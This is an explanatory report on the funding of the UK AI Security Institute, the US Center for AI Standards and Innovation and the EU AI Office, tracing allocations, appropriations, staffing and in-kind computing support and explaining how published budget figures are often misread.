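# The budgets of the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU AI Office

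## The three bodies and how public money reaches them

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office are public bodies that test or supervise frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable available. Governments created all three in the winter of 2023–24. Each is part of a larger organisation and receives a share of its budget. The size of those shares drew more attention in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving their models, and politicians in London and Washington began to argue about how much more to spend.

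### Identities and mandates

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British body in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and grew out of a taskforce to which the government had promised £100 million earlier that year. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. DSIT's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime as the institute's concerns and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT in July 2026, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. Responsibility for the institute passes to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, according to that department's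 fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*.

AISI has no power over developers. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* contrasts it with a regulator, since it neither approves nor bans models. Its pre-deployment testing (testing by an outside body before the developer releases the model) depends on voluntary agreements, and developers can withhold models from it. In September 2026 the institute disclosed that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The next month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that its scientists were testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

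The American body has had three names, and a search for its funding has to cover all of them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department, established it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, following a directive from President Biden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's web page for the body is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards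 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Apart from the new terms, the list of tasks on that page is almost word for word the same as Lutnick's 2025 list.

CAISI also works by voluntary agreement. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). No one in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to heed its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that July. The centre had no basis in statute in January 2026, when MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described plans to give it one. This helps explain why a commerce secretary could rename and redirect it by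 press release. Its place in the hierarchy has since become less clear. The administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November. The head of NIST is also the centre's acting director.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, established the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. The Office has kept its name and remains part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. It is a regulator, and under the EU AI Act it supervises the providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's category for models that can do many tasks.

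Providers of new GPAI models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Office could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it can. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini list its powers in the firm's WSGR Data Advisor:

- to request information and documentation;
- to obtain access to a model and evaluate it;
- to require a provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk;
- in serious cases, to request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
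- to impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A provider that withholds access the Office has required risks a fine for that alone. Unlike AISI and CAISI, the Office therefore has a legal means of gaining access to a model. It has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and how often it will use its legal power is hard to predict. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

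### The three budget routes

In Britain, a minister usually gives the first public figure in a speech, a press release or the Budget (the Chancellor's statement on tax and spending). The announcement alone does not authorise spending. In a Spending Review, the Treasury sets each department's annual spending limits for several years, with separate limits for day-to-day costs and investment. The 2025 review set the day-to-day limits up to 2028–29. A sum announced between reviews may raise the department's limit, or it may be money already within that limit.

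The department then divides its total among its programmes. AISI's allocation is the sum the department plans to give it in a financial year. Parliament votes money for the department as a whole, so the vote does not settle AISI's share. After the year ends, the department's accounts show the outturn, which is what it actually spent. AISI is part of a department and not a separate legal body, so its outturn is one item within much larger totals. From 2026–27, it will probably fall under the Cabinet Office.

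In the United States, the process starts with the President's nonbinding budget request, due in early February for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. The House and Senate appropriations committees each write a bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and Related Agencies, which includes NIST's money. The two chambers then have to agree on one text, which the President signs. Only this law, an appropriation, lets an agency spend a stated sum. The act for fiscal year 2026 provided $82.619 billion in all, including $11.132 billion for the Commerce Department, according to *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, a Congressional Research Service report (James, 2026). CAISI's $10 million is about 0.09 percent of the department's share. Sums that small are set out in the explanatory statement that accompanies the act, where the committees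 divide NIST's total among particular activities. Agencies normally follow this statement, although it is not part of the act's text.

Congress often misses the October deadline. President Trump signed the 2026 act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the year it funded. When Congress is late, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, mostly at the previous year's level. Without one, agencies whose funding has lapsed must stop all but essential work. Continuing resolutions also tend to bar new programmes, so a body that expects a budget increase may wait months for it and then have only the rest of the year to spend it.

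An authorisation is a separate kind of law that sets up a programme and may name a funding level. It is easy to mistake for funding, but it provides no money by itself. In July 2026, FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* that a bill from the House science committee would provide CAISI with $20 million a year, though a bill from that committee can only authorise that amount. According to the same article, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million, and CAISI had received $10 million for fiscal year 2026.

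The EU plans its spending further ahead than the UK or the US. Its member states, with the European Parliament's consent, adopt a seven-year framework that caps spending under broad headings. The current framework covers 2021 to 2027. Each year the Commission drafts a budget within those caps, usually by early summer, and the member states and the Parliament amend and adopt it towards the end of the year.

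The AI Office receives public money as staff posts and programme funds. The Commission assigns staff to the Office and pays most of them as part of its own administration, so a headcount is often more informative than a sum in euros. The Office draws on spending programmes such as Digital Europe, the EU's fund for digital technology, for contracts, studies and outside evaluators. EU budget tables list two figures for most programmes. Commitments are the total new obligations the Commission may enter into during the year. Payments are the cash it may pay out that year, much of it for contracts from earlier years.

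The three calendars do not line up:

| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget year | 1 April to 31 March | 1 October to 30 September | 1 January to 31 December |
| What "2026" covers | 2026–27 began in April 2026 | Fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025 | The calendar year 2026 |
| Multi-year plan | Spending Review | No binding equivalent | Seven-year framework |
| Before the full budget passes | Parliament votes an advance for the first months | Continuing resolution, or a shutdown | Roughly a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month |

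The UK's 2026–27 financial year and the US fiscal year 2026 overlap for only six months, from April to September 2026. If all three bodies tested a model in November 2026, the work would fall in 2026–27 for AISI, fiscal year 2027 for CAISI and calendar year 2026 for the AI Office.

### One sum at five stages

In July 2026, Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November, the Associated Press report on ABC News put it at about eight times. The ratios could both be correct, since the reporters may have used different years, exchange rates or stages of the budget. Using different budget stages can produce the widest gaps.

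Suppose a US president announces $100 million over four years for a new Model Testing Office. The total includes $40 million that Congress had already promised to an older programme, so only $60 million is new, or $15 million a year. The president requests $20 million for the first year. The science committees get a law passed that authorises $30 million a year, but authorisation alone gives the Office no money to spend. The appropriations committees have less money to distribute than they hoped, so they put $15 million in the explanatory statement, and the parent agency allocates that amount. The appropriations act comes four months late, and hiring starts later still. By the end of the year the Office has spent $11 million. It owes a computing supplier another $3 million, payable the following year, and the last $1 million goes unused.

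Reporters could give the Office's budget as $100 million, $20 million, $30 million, $15 million or $11 million, and each figure would have a document to support it. Only the last two help much in estimating how much testing the Office could do that year. The $15 million is its allocation, the money it had available, and the $11 million is what it spent. A wide gap between allocation and spending suggests trouble with hiring or contracts, which a larger budget would not by itself fix.

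AISI's funding process has no equivalent of the American authorisation. British departments bid to the Treasury largely in private, so the public usually sees an announcement, sometimes an allocation, and much later an outturn. In the EU, the $3 million computing contract would count as a commitment in the first year and as a payment in the second.

### Questions to ask of any figure

The AI Security Institute's website lists £66 million "in funding per financial year". The wording suggests that this is an allocation. The institute's actual spending is the outturn, which has to be looked up separately.

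The size of a funding increase depends on the period it covers. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, but The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no number of years. Over one year, the addition would nearly triple the £66 million, while over four years it would add £30 million a year, an increase of less than half. For American figures, it also matters whether the year began under a continuing resolution.

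All three bodies do more than test models. AISI also researches how to keep AI systems under control and can mobilise more than £15 million in grants to outside teams. CAISI helps to develop voluntary standards, assesses foreign models and represents American interests abroad. The AI Office led the drafting of a code of practice for GPAI providers and coordinates a network of "AI Factories", both of which the OECD lists alongside its enforcement work. Dividing any of these budgets by the number of models tested would therefore overstate the cost of a test, by a different margin for each body.

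The cash budget leaves out in-kind support, meaning resources that a body receives without paying for them from its own budget. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and developers let it examine models before release. Edwards notes that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies also take part through an interagency taskforce. In-kind support can be worth more than the cash. For a separate British biosecurity initiative in the same Budget, the industry association techUK counted £165 million of public money in *Budget Bytes*, and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

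## Tracing the UK money

AISI's budget was £69 million in the financial year 2025–26 and is £60 million for 2026–27. The government's published plan gives it £60 million in each of the three years after that. These figures are all allocations, and official documents contain much less about what AISI spent. Official publicity also mentions two larger sums that are not yearly budgets: the £100 million that ministers promised AISI's predecessor in 2023 and the £1.5 billion of public computing that AISI can use.

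### The taskforce's £100 million

On 24 April 2023, Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, which the government renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce later that year. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, described the money as "initial start-up funding" and gave no period for spending it, so it provides no basis for calling the sum a yearly budget.

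At that stage ministers wanted the taskforce to do much more than test models, so the £100 million was not just a testing budget. The taskforce was to spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying these models for public services. Foundation models are AI systems that can do many different tasks after being trained on very large amounts of data. Ministers expected the first pilots within six months. They mentioned quicker diagnoses in healthcare and less preparation time for teachers, so a hospital pilot would have been a proper use of the money.

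By the time ministers appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair that summer, the emphasis had shifted to AI safety research, which came first among the taskforce's duties in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The funding was still "an initial £100 million". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer of 28 September, the minister Camrose (2023) again called it start-up funding. None of the three statements tied the money to particular years.

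They also gave no figure for what the taskforce had spent, and its actual spending up to November 2023, when AISI took over, remains unclear. The Frontier AI Taskforce had 14 researchers when a minister answered a question about them, in an answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. At an assumed cost of £200,000 each per year, they would have cost £1.4 million over six months. Computing, contracts and pilots could have cost far more, so this is no guide to the total.

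DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request put the department's costs for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 at £27.7 million. The summit fell in the same financial year as the taskforce's work, but DSIT did not say that the taskforce had paid for it, so there is no basis for subtracting the £27.7 million from the £100 million. DSIT answered that request in 18 days, and a similar one might settle how much of its money the taskforce used.

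### The figures year by year

| Financial year | Sum | Stage | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023–24, no end date | £100 million | Announced, April 2023 | Start-up money for the taskforce |
| 2023–24 | No separate line | Outturn | AISI replaced the taskforce during the year |
| 2024–25 | Nil recorded | Outturn | Misleading, since AISI was already at work |
| 2025–26 | £66 million | Allocated, April 2025 | First allocation |
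| 2025–26 | £69 million | Allocated, revised late in the year | £3 million more |
| 2025–26 | No separate line | Outturn | Part of larger totals in DSIT's accounts |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | Allocated, October 2025 | Unchanged in May 2026 |
| 2027–28 | £60 million | Allocated, October 2025 | |
| 2028–29 | £60 million | Allocated, October 2025 | |
| 2029–30 | £60 million | Allocated, October 2025 | £240 million over the four years |
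| No years given | £120 million | Announced, October 2026 | Promised as additional money |

The first allocation comes from the research budget that DSIT (2025) published on 4 April. The figures from 2026–27 onwards come from a longer plan that DSIT (2025) issued on 30 October. DSIT called these figures a guide and warned that actual spending might differ. It also kept the freedom to move money between years and programmes, and an adjustment of this kind raised AISI's 2025–26 budget from £66 million to £69 million.

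DSIT recorded no research spending by AISI in 2024–25 because, it said, AISI began only at the start of 2025–26. The nil figure appears in a memorandum on the Supplementary Estimate, the revised budget that a department puts to Parliament late in the financial year. The institute is older than that, since it already existed when Kyle (2025) renamed it some weeks before 2025–26 began. In April 2025, DSIT itself described the £66 million as "continued investment".

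The most likely explanation for the nil figure is that DSIT counted AISI's costs under another heading until AISI received its own budget line in April 2025. That heading may have been "Other DSIT programmes", where the memorandum's figures imply spending of about £624 million in 2024–25, but AISI's share is unknown. Taken literally, the nil figure would mean that AISI's funding rose from nothing to £69 million in a year.

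DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, published on 14 July, has no separate line for AISI in its breakdown of spending by main area (DSIT, 2026). The breakdown does list the research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), at £9.65 billion, and a single scientific facility, Diamond Light Source, at £181 million.

DSIT underspent its investment budget by £132 million and explained roughly £104 million of that. The explained amount includes £21.3 million in its AI group, which it attributed to a supercomputer project. DSIT did not list AISI among the causes, which is mild evidence that AISI spent most of its allocation, though the unexplained remainder could easily include an AISI shortfall of a few million pounds.

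AISI's move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office will make its next figures harder to follow. When several cyber security bodies moved the other way in June 2025, the government transferred their budgets only in that year's Supplementary Estimate. If the government does the same for AISI, its £60 million will move to the Cabinet Office's accounts in early 2027. Someone comparing DSIT's figures from year to year could then mistake the transfer for a cut.

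### The fall after 2025–26

AISI's budget falls in cash terms to £60 million in 2026–27. That is £6 million (9.1 percent) less than the £66 million it was first allocated for 2025–26, and £9 million (13 percent) less than the revised 2025–26 budget of £69 million. DSIT (2026) made the comparison with the revised budget in its Main Estimate memorandum of 27 May, which explains the budget it asked Parliament to approve for 2026–27. That comparison also better reflects what AISI had to give up, because £69 million was its budget by the end of 2025–26.

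The only reason DSIT gave for the reduction was that it was in line with the Spending Review settlement, and it did not explain that decision. A footnote in the October 2025 plan adds that the funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations" over the period, but it is not obvious how £60 million maintains operations that cost £66 million or more the year before. Some of the 2025–26 money may have been for one-off items. For example, AISI opened a £5 million grant fund in March 2025, and if most of those payments fell in 2025–26, their end would account for much of the gap. DSIT has not said whether this happened.

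In the same plan, UKRI's allocation rises by 13 percent between 2025–26 and 2029–30, and funding for the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards of measurement, rises by nearly 12 percent. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which supports high-risk science, more than doubles, from £184 million to £400 million. Of the nine lines in the table, only AISI's and the British contribution to EU research programmes end lower than they began. DSIT gave technical reasons for the fall in the EU contribution, such as the winding down of a guarantee scheme.

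AISI's plan extends to 2029–30 because DSIT's research budget counts as investment, even where it pays for salaries. The 2025 Spending Review fixed investment budgets for a year longer than day-to-day ones. This gives AISI some certainty, but a sum fixed in cash buys less each year as prices rise.

The official tool for measuring this loss is the GDP deflator, an index of prices across the whole economy that the Treasury publishes and updates. To express a later budget in 2025–26 prices, one divides the cash sum by the index for its own year and multiplies by the index for 2025–26. The official index will not rise at a perfectly steady rate, but steady rates of 2 and 3 percent show the size of the effect:

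| AISI's allocation, £ million | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In cash | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| In 2025–26 prices, with inflation of 2 percent | 58.8 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| In 2025–26 prices, with inflation of 3 percent | 58.3 | 56.6 | 54.9 | 53.3 |

By 2029–30, AISI's budget would be worth 16 to 19 percent less than the original £66 million, and 20 to 23 percent less than the revised £69 million. DSIT says its total research budget will grow in real terms over the same period. If AI specialists' pay rises faster than general prices, AISI's buying power will fall by more than these percentages.

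Official descriptions do not make the fall in yearly funding clear. DSIT's July 2026 annual report referred to "£240 million continued investment" in AISI. Both the total and the word "continued" are accurate, but the phrase appears in a passage on record research spending, with no mention nearby that £240 million over four years is less per year than AISI had before. In June 2026, AISI's website still listed £66 million beside the words "long-term resourcing commitments", two months after the yearly figure had dropped to £60 million.

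The £120 million that the government promised in October 2026 would more than reverse the fall if it is new money and arrives by March 2030. Keeping AISI at its 2025–26 level of £69 million in real terms for four years would take about £290 million with inflation of 2 percent, or £297 million with inflation of 3 percent. The published plan provides £240 million, so £50 million to £57 million of the promised money would make up the shortfall. The remaining £63 million to £70 million would be growth, or £16 million to £18 million a year if spread evenly.

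### Staff, grants and contracts

DSIT has published AISI's allocation as a single line, with no breakdown into pay, grants and purchases. Parliament receives that line only as background, in a table of research spending that DSIT attached to the estimate at the request of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. DSIT noted that the figures in the table are not a firm commitment.

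People are probably the largest cost. AISI and the department both report that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, compared with the taskforce's 14 researchers in 2023. It also has policy, strategy and operations teams, but neither source gives their size. AISI recruits from competitors that pay high salaries. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

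AISI's 2026–27 budget of £60 million works out at £600,000 for each of its 100 technical staff, but each is likely to cost far less than that, because the budget also covers everything else AISI does. If each cost £150,000 a year, including pension and employer's taxes, together they would cost £15 million, a quarter of the budget. At £250,000 each, they would cost £25 million, or about 42 percent. AISI's job advertisements give salary ranges, but estimating the pay bill from them would also require the number of people in each grade.

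Under the same assumption, if technical staff cost £25 million in 2026–27 and their pay rises by 3 percent a year, those staff will cost £2.3 million more by 2029–30. With a flat budget, AISI would have to find that money by making fewer grants, buying less or leaving posts empty.

AISI's budget line probably doesn't include all of its costs. It can use the lawyers, human resources staff and buildings of its parent department, DSIT, which had a separate administration budget of £410.7 million for 2026–27 to cover such central costs. An independent institute would need more than £60 million to do the same work if it had to pay for these services itself.

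Grants are easier to trace, at least in announcements. The clearest case is the Challenge Fund of March 2025, which offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the maximum size, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Researchers and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. Eligible topics included preventing misuse, protecting finance, healthcare and energy systems, and keeping autonomous AI under human oversight. AISI gave priority to work that would not happen without its support.

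There are two other main schemes. The Systemic Safety Grants, which began before AISI took its present name, support research on risks that arise as AI spreads through society. The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and outside organisations contribute to it alongside AISI. AISI says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants, which may include money from partners. Because of this, and because AISI gives no period for the £15 million, subtracting it from a single year's £60 million would not give a reliable figure for the testing budget.

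If AISI paid the whole £15 million itself over three years, grants would take £5 million a year, about 8 percent of its budget. The grants support research in universities and other organisations. That research may improve later tests, but the grants do not pay for AISI staff to carry them out.

Contracts are the hardest part to add up. Departments publish notices when they award larger contracts, but notices for AISI's purchases normally list its parent department as the buyer, so finding them depends on whether the description mentions AISI. Notices also tend to give the maximum value over several years, and counting that as one year's spending would repeat the mistake people make with the £100 million.

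### What "priority access" to public computing means

AISI has priority access to public computing from two programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale programme. The AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded supercomputers for AI research, including Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. An exascale computer can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second.

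These machines serve researchers across the country, and demand exceeds capacity. Priority means AISI's work can go ahead of other users' or draw on time reserved for it. AISI has not published how many hours it receives. The support is in kind, so AISI cannot turn unused hours into cash to hire another engineer.

The £1.5 billion is roughly what the government is committing to the machines, not the value of AISI's share. Suppose the whole programme cost £1.5 billion over five years, or £300 million a year. If AISI used 2 percent of the capacity, its share would be worth £6 million a year. At 10 percent, it would be worth £30 million, half its cash budget. Without usage figures, the true value could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

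AISI can use the hours on public machines to run openly available models, train small models for experiments and develop methods of overseeing AI systems. The hours are less useful for testing closed models, such as those of OpenAI or Anthropic, because the developer normally keeps the model on its own servers and supplies the computing.

The budget documents list AISI's funding separately from the money for public computing, although the computing money moves between headings. In the April 2025 allocations, DSIT placed the AI Research Resource within UKRI's £8.8 billion and gave AISI its own line. A month later, DSIT's Main Estimate memorandum for 2025–26 temporarily put the AI Research Resource under the department's own core budget, with a transfer to UKRI planned during the year. For 2026–27, DSIT attributed most of a £150.3 million increase in its Digital Economy Unit's budget to the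 AI Research Resource and to Sovereign AI, a fund that invests in British AI companies. The increase is two and a half times AISI's whole budget. In an October 2025 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister also listed public computing and research through AISI as separate commitments.

The supercomputer project was probably not part of AISI's £69 million. DSIT's AI group spent £21.3 million less than planned in 2025–26 because of that project. If the project had been in AISI's budget, AISI would have lost nearly a third of its money for the year, and nothing in DSIT's account suggests that it did.

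### How the totals go wrong

The documents support only a fall of 9 or 13 percent in AISI's budget after 2025–26, depending on the starting figure. A common error is to read the £100 million of 2023 as a yearly budget, which makes AISI's first allocation of £66 million look like a cut of a third and its £60 million for 2026–27 look like a cut of 40 percent from the 2023 figure. AISI's budget can't be compared with the taskforce's yearly spending, because nobody outside government knows what that was.

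The opposite mistake is to add the £1.5 billion computing programme to AISI's £60 million budget for the year. The total, £1.56 billion, is 26 times the actual budget. The April 2023 press release could lead to a similar mistake, because it described the taskforce's £100 million as coming on top of about £900 million for a supercomputer and the AI Research Resource. A hurried reader could conclude that the taskforce had £1 billion, although its role in the larger programme was to help ensure that the money went to the right uses.

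The government has published more computing figures since then. The July 2026 annual report lists £1 billion for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report lists £2 billion for a twentyfold expansion of British computing capacity by 2030. These two figures, AISI's £1.5 billion and the original £900 million are for programmes that partly overlap, so adding all four would count some machines more than once.

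The Main Estimate for 2026–27 includes £240 million for UKRI's large-scale computing in that year alone. AISI's planned funding is also £240 million, but over the four years to 2029–30, so the two figures can be confused.

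## Tracing the US money up to fiscal year 2026

Congress set aside $10 million for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in fiscal year 2024 and up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026, by which time the center had a new name and the administration had changed. For fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration requested a much larger AI programme at NIST, but a continuing resolution left the request unfunded.

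| Fiscal year | Sum | Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Explanatory statement, March 2024 | Setting up the institute |
| 2025 | $47.7 million on top of $35.0 million | Request | The institute and NIST's other AI work |
| 2025 | $10.0 million | NIST's plan, June 2025 | AI work at NIST, with no sum named for the institute |
| 2026 | No increase | Request | All of NIST, with large cuts |
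| 2026 | $6 million | Senate committee's proposal | CAISI |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | House committee's proposal | CAISI |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement, January 2026 | CAISI, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work |
| 2026 | $11.0 million | NIST's figure for the current level | CAISI |

### The first $10 million

The US AI Safety Institute had no appropriation of its own when it opened in November 2023. Fiscal year 2024 had just begun, and NIST was running on a continuing resolution, so it had to start the institute with its existing money and staff, which were limited. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* lists $35.0 million and 28 positions for the existing programme of AI research, standards and testing.

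Congress first funded the institute in March 2024, in that year's appropriations package. Two Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, had asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for the money in a letter. They welcomed the "$10 million in initial funding" in a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

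That phrase leaves open whether $10 million was a maximum or a minimum. Appropriators normally settle this in the explanatory statement by writing either "up to $10,000,000", which lets NIST spend less, or "no less than $10,000,000", which requires it to spend at least that much. In the 2026 statement they used both forms, one for CAISI and the other for NIST's AI work as a whole.

The statement has more authority than an ordinary committee document. Section 4 of the 2024 act, summarised in the Congressional Record (2024), gives it the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a conference committee, the joint body that settles differences between House and Senate bills. NIST therefore has to treat it as the agreed instructions of both chambers, but the statement does not give the institute a legal claim to the money. The appropriations committees enforce their instructions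 mainly by controlling the next year's budget and by approving or refusing requests to move money between purposes.

The $10 million came in a year when NIST's core research budget shrank by $33.3 million. The institute's money is part of an account called Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which pays for NIST's laboratories. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025), a presentation by the acting director of the agency's Program Coordination Office, puts that account at $890.5 million in 2023 and $857.2 million in 2024, excluding projects that members of Congress had added for outside organisations. With those projects included, the account rose to $1.08 billion in 2024, but NIST still had to fit a new institute into a smaller core budget.

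### The request for 2025

For fiscal year 2025, NIST asked for an additional $47.7 million and 44 positions, which would have expanded its AI programme from $35.0 million to $82.7 million and from 28 positions to 72. NIST based the request on President Biden's executive order on AI. It divided the work between the institute, which was to write guidelines and evaluate dangerous capabilities, and broader research on AI standards and testing, including help for organisations that use NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

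NIST did not divide the $47.7 million between the two parts, so the whole sum cannot be called a request for the institute. NIST prepared the figures before the 2024 act passed and measured the increase against the continuing resolution. The $35.0 million base therefore probably leaves out the institute's first $10 million.

Most of the increase would have gone to other organisations:

| Type of spending | $ million | Share of the increase |
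|---|---|---|
| Grants | 14.0 | 29 percent |
| Research and development contracts | 13.5 | 28 percent |
| Pay and benefits | 5.7 | 12 percent |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 5.1 | 11 percent |
| Other services, equipment, supplies and travel | 9.5 | 20 percent |

The 44 positions were for 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists, 10 social scientists, four programme managers and four administrative staff. NIST assumed a quarter of this staff time would go unfilled in the first year, so it counted the 44 positions as 33 full-time equivalents. The highest salary on the list was $163,796.

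NIST gave one measure of what the money would achieve, the number of benchmarks it would evaluate on new AI testbeds. It expected to evaluate three in 2025 and 12 in 2029 with the increase, and none in any year without it. Agencies have a reason to make the unfunded case look bleak. The forecast of zero also covered only the new testbeds, and NIST published evaluations of AI models anyway in the following years.

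Congress never passed a regular 2025 appropriation for NIST. In March 2025 it adopted a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year, which kept NIST's core research money at $857.2 million and provided none of the requested $47.7 million. NIST's total budget fell 21 percent, from $1.46 billion to $1.157 billion. The whole $303 million drop came from ending the outside projects that members of Congress had added the year before, so it was not a cut to AI research.

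NIST found some money for AI within the flat budget. Szakal said on 11 June 2025 that the agency planned to invest $10.0 million of its base research funding in AI that year, and $8.0 million in quantum science. NIST had asked for more research money in these two fields, and his list of AI tasks closely followed the wording of the failed request. NIST was probably paying for about a fifth of the AI increase it had requested by taking money from other work.

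This $10.0 million may not be the institute's budget for 2025, although it equals the sum for the year before. Szakal did not mention the institute, and his list included general research and technical standards. The institute may have received most of the $10.0 million, a small part of it, or money from the older $35.0 million programme as well. When Szakal spoke, less than four months of the fiscal year remained, and he still described the investment as a plan.

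### Staff losses and the new name

NIST lost about 420 employees between the change of administration in January 2025 and that May. Some left under a deferred resignation programme, which kept them on the payroll for some months, and others took early retirement or a cash payment. NIST also cut its probationary staff, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection.

The research account supported 2,650 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2024. If all 420 losses had come from that account, they would amount to 16 percent of that total, but some of the people who left probably worked elsewhere in NIST. Szakal gave no breakdown by unit. The institute was little more than a year old when the cuts began, so an unusually large share of its staff may have been on probation. Heavy losses there are therefore plausible, but confirming them would require a headcount.

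These departures came before Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June, so the renaming can't have caused them. The renaming also didn't add or remove any money. The institute had no account of its own to close or transfer, and the Senate's appropriators treated CAISI as the same body under a new name. The 2024 and 2026 figures can therefore go in one series, but a search for them has to cover both names.

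The administration's budget request for 2026 was a larger threat to NIST's work. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* requested $831.9 million, 28 percent less than the agency's 2025 budget. It proposed cutting 556 laboratory positions, some of them already vacant, and requested no increase for any programme.

NIST named AI and quantum science as priorities and said that cuts elsewhere would let it invest in both. In the group of laboratory programmes where it had placed the failed AI request, it listed work on smart infrastructure and health IT for reduction or closure and did not mention AI. However, the document attached no new money to the AI priority, and neither its current nor its proposed organisation chart includes the institute or CAISI.

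### What Congress enacted for 2026

Congress rejected most of the cuts. The Senate appropriations committee proposed keeping NIST's basic AI research at its 2024 level and adding $6 million for CAISI. It encouraged NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release and to start such tests with companies during fiscal year 2026. It also wanted NIST to prioritize capabilities that could cause large-scale catastrophic harm.

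The House committee proposed less for NIST overall than the Senate committee, $1.28 billion against $1.6 billion, but more for CAISI. It proposed giving CAISI up to $10 million to evaluate the national security capabilities of Chinese and American frontier models. CAISI was to compare the two countries' models, estimate the gap between them and assess Chinese attempts to exploit American systems.

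The final agreement took the amount and the words "up to" from the House, and a broader purpose from the Senate. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the explanatory statement, under which NIST is to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on its ongoing AI research and measurement science, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand its AI efforts through CAISI.

The two phrases protect NIST's AI work much better than they protect CAISI. NIST would fall below its minimum if it spent only $50 million on AI. But it could follow both instructions by spending $55 million on AI, with only $4 million of that going to CAISI and the other $51 million to NIST's laboratories. If CAISI gets the full $10 million, at least $45 million remains for AI work elsewhere in the agency.

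The committees had some means of enforcing their instructions. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies had to submit spending plans within 45 days, or by 9 March 2026 for NIST. Agencies also needed the committees' approval before cutting any programme, project or activity listed in the report. It is uncertain how much this helps CAISI, because the committees would find it hard to object to a sum below a limit they had set.

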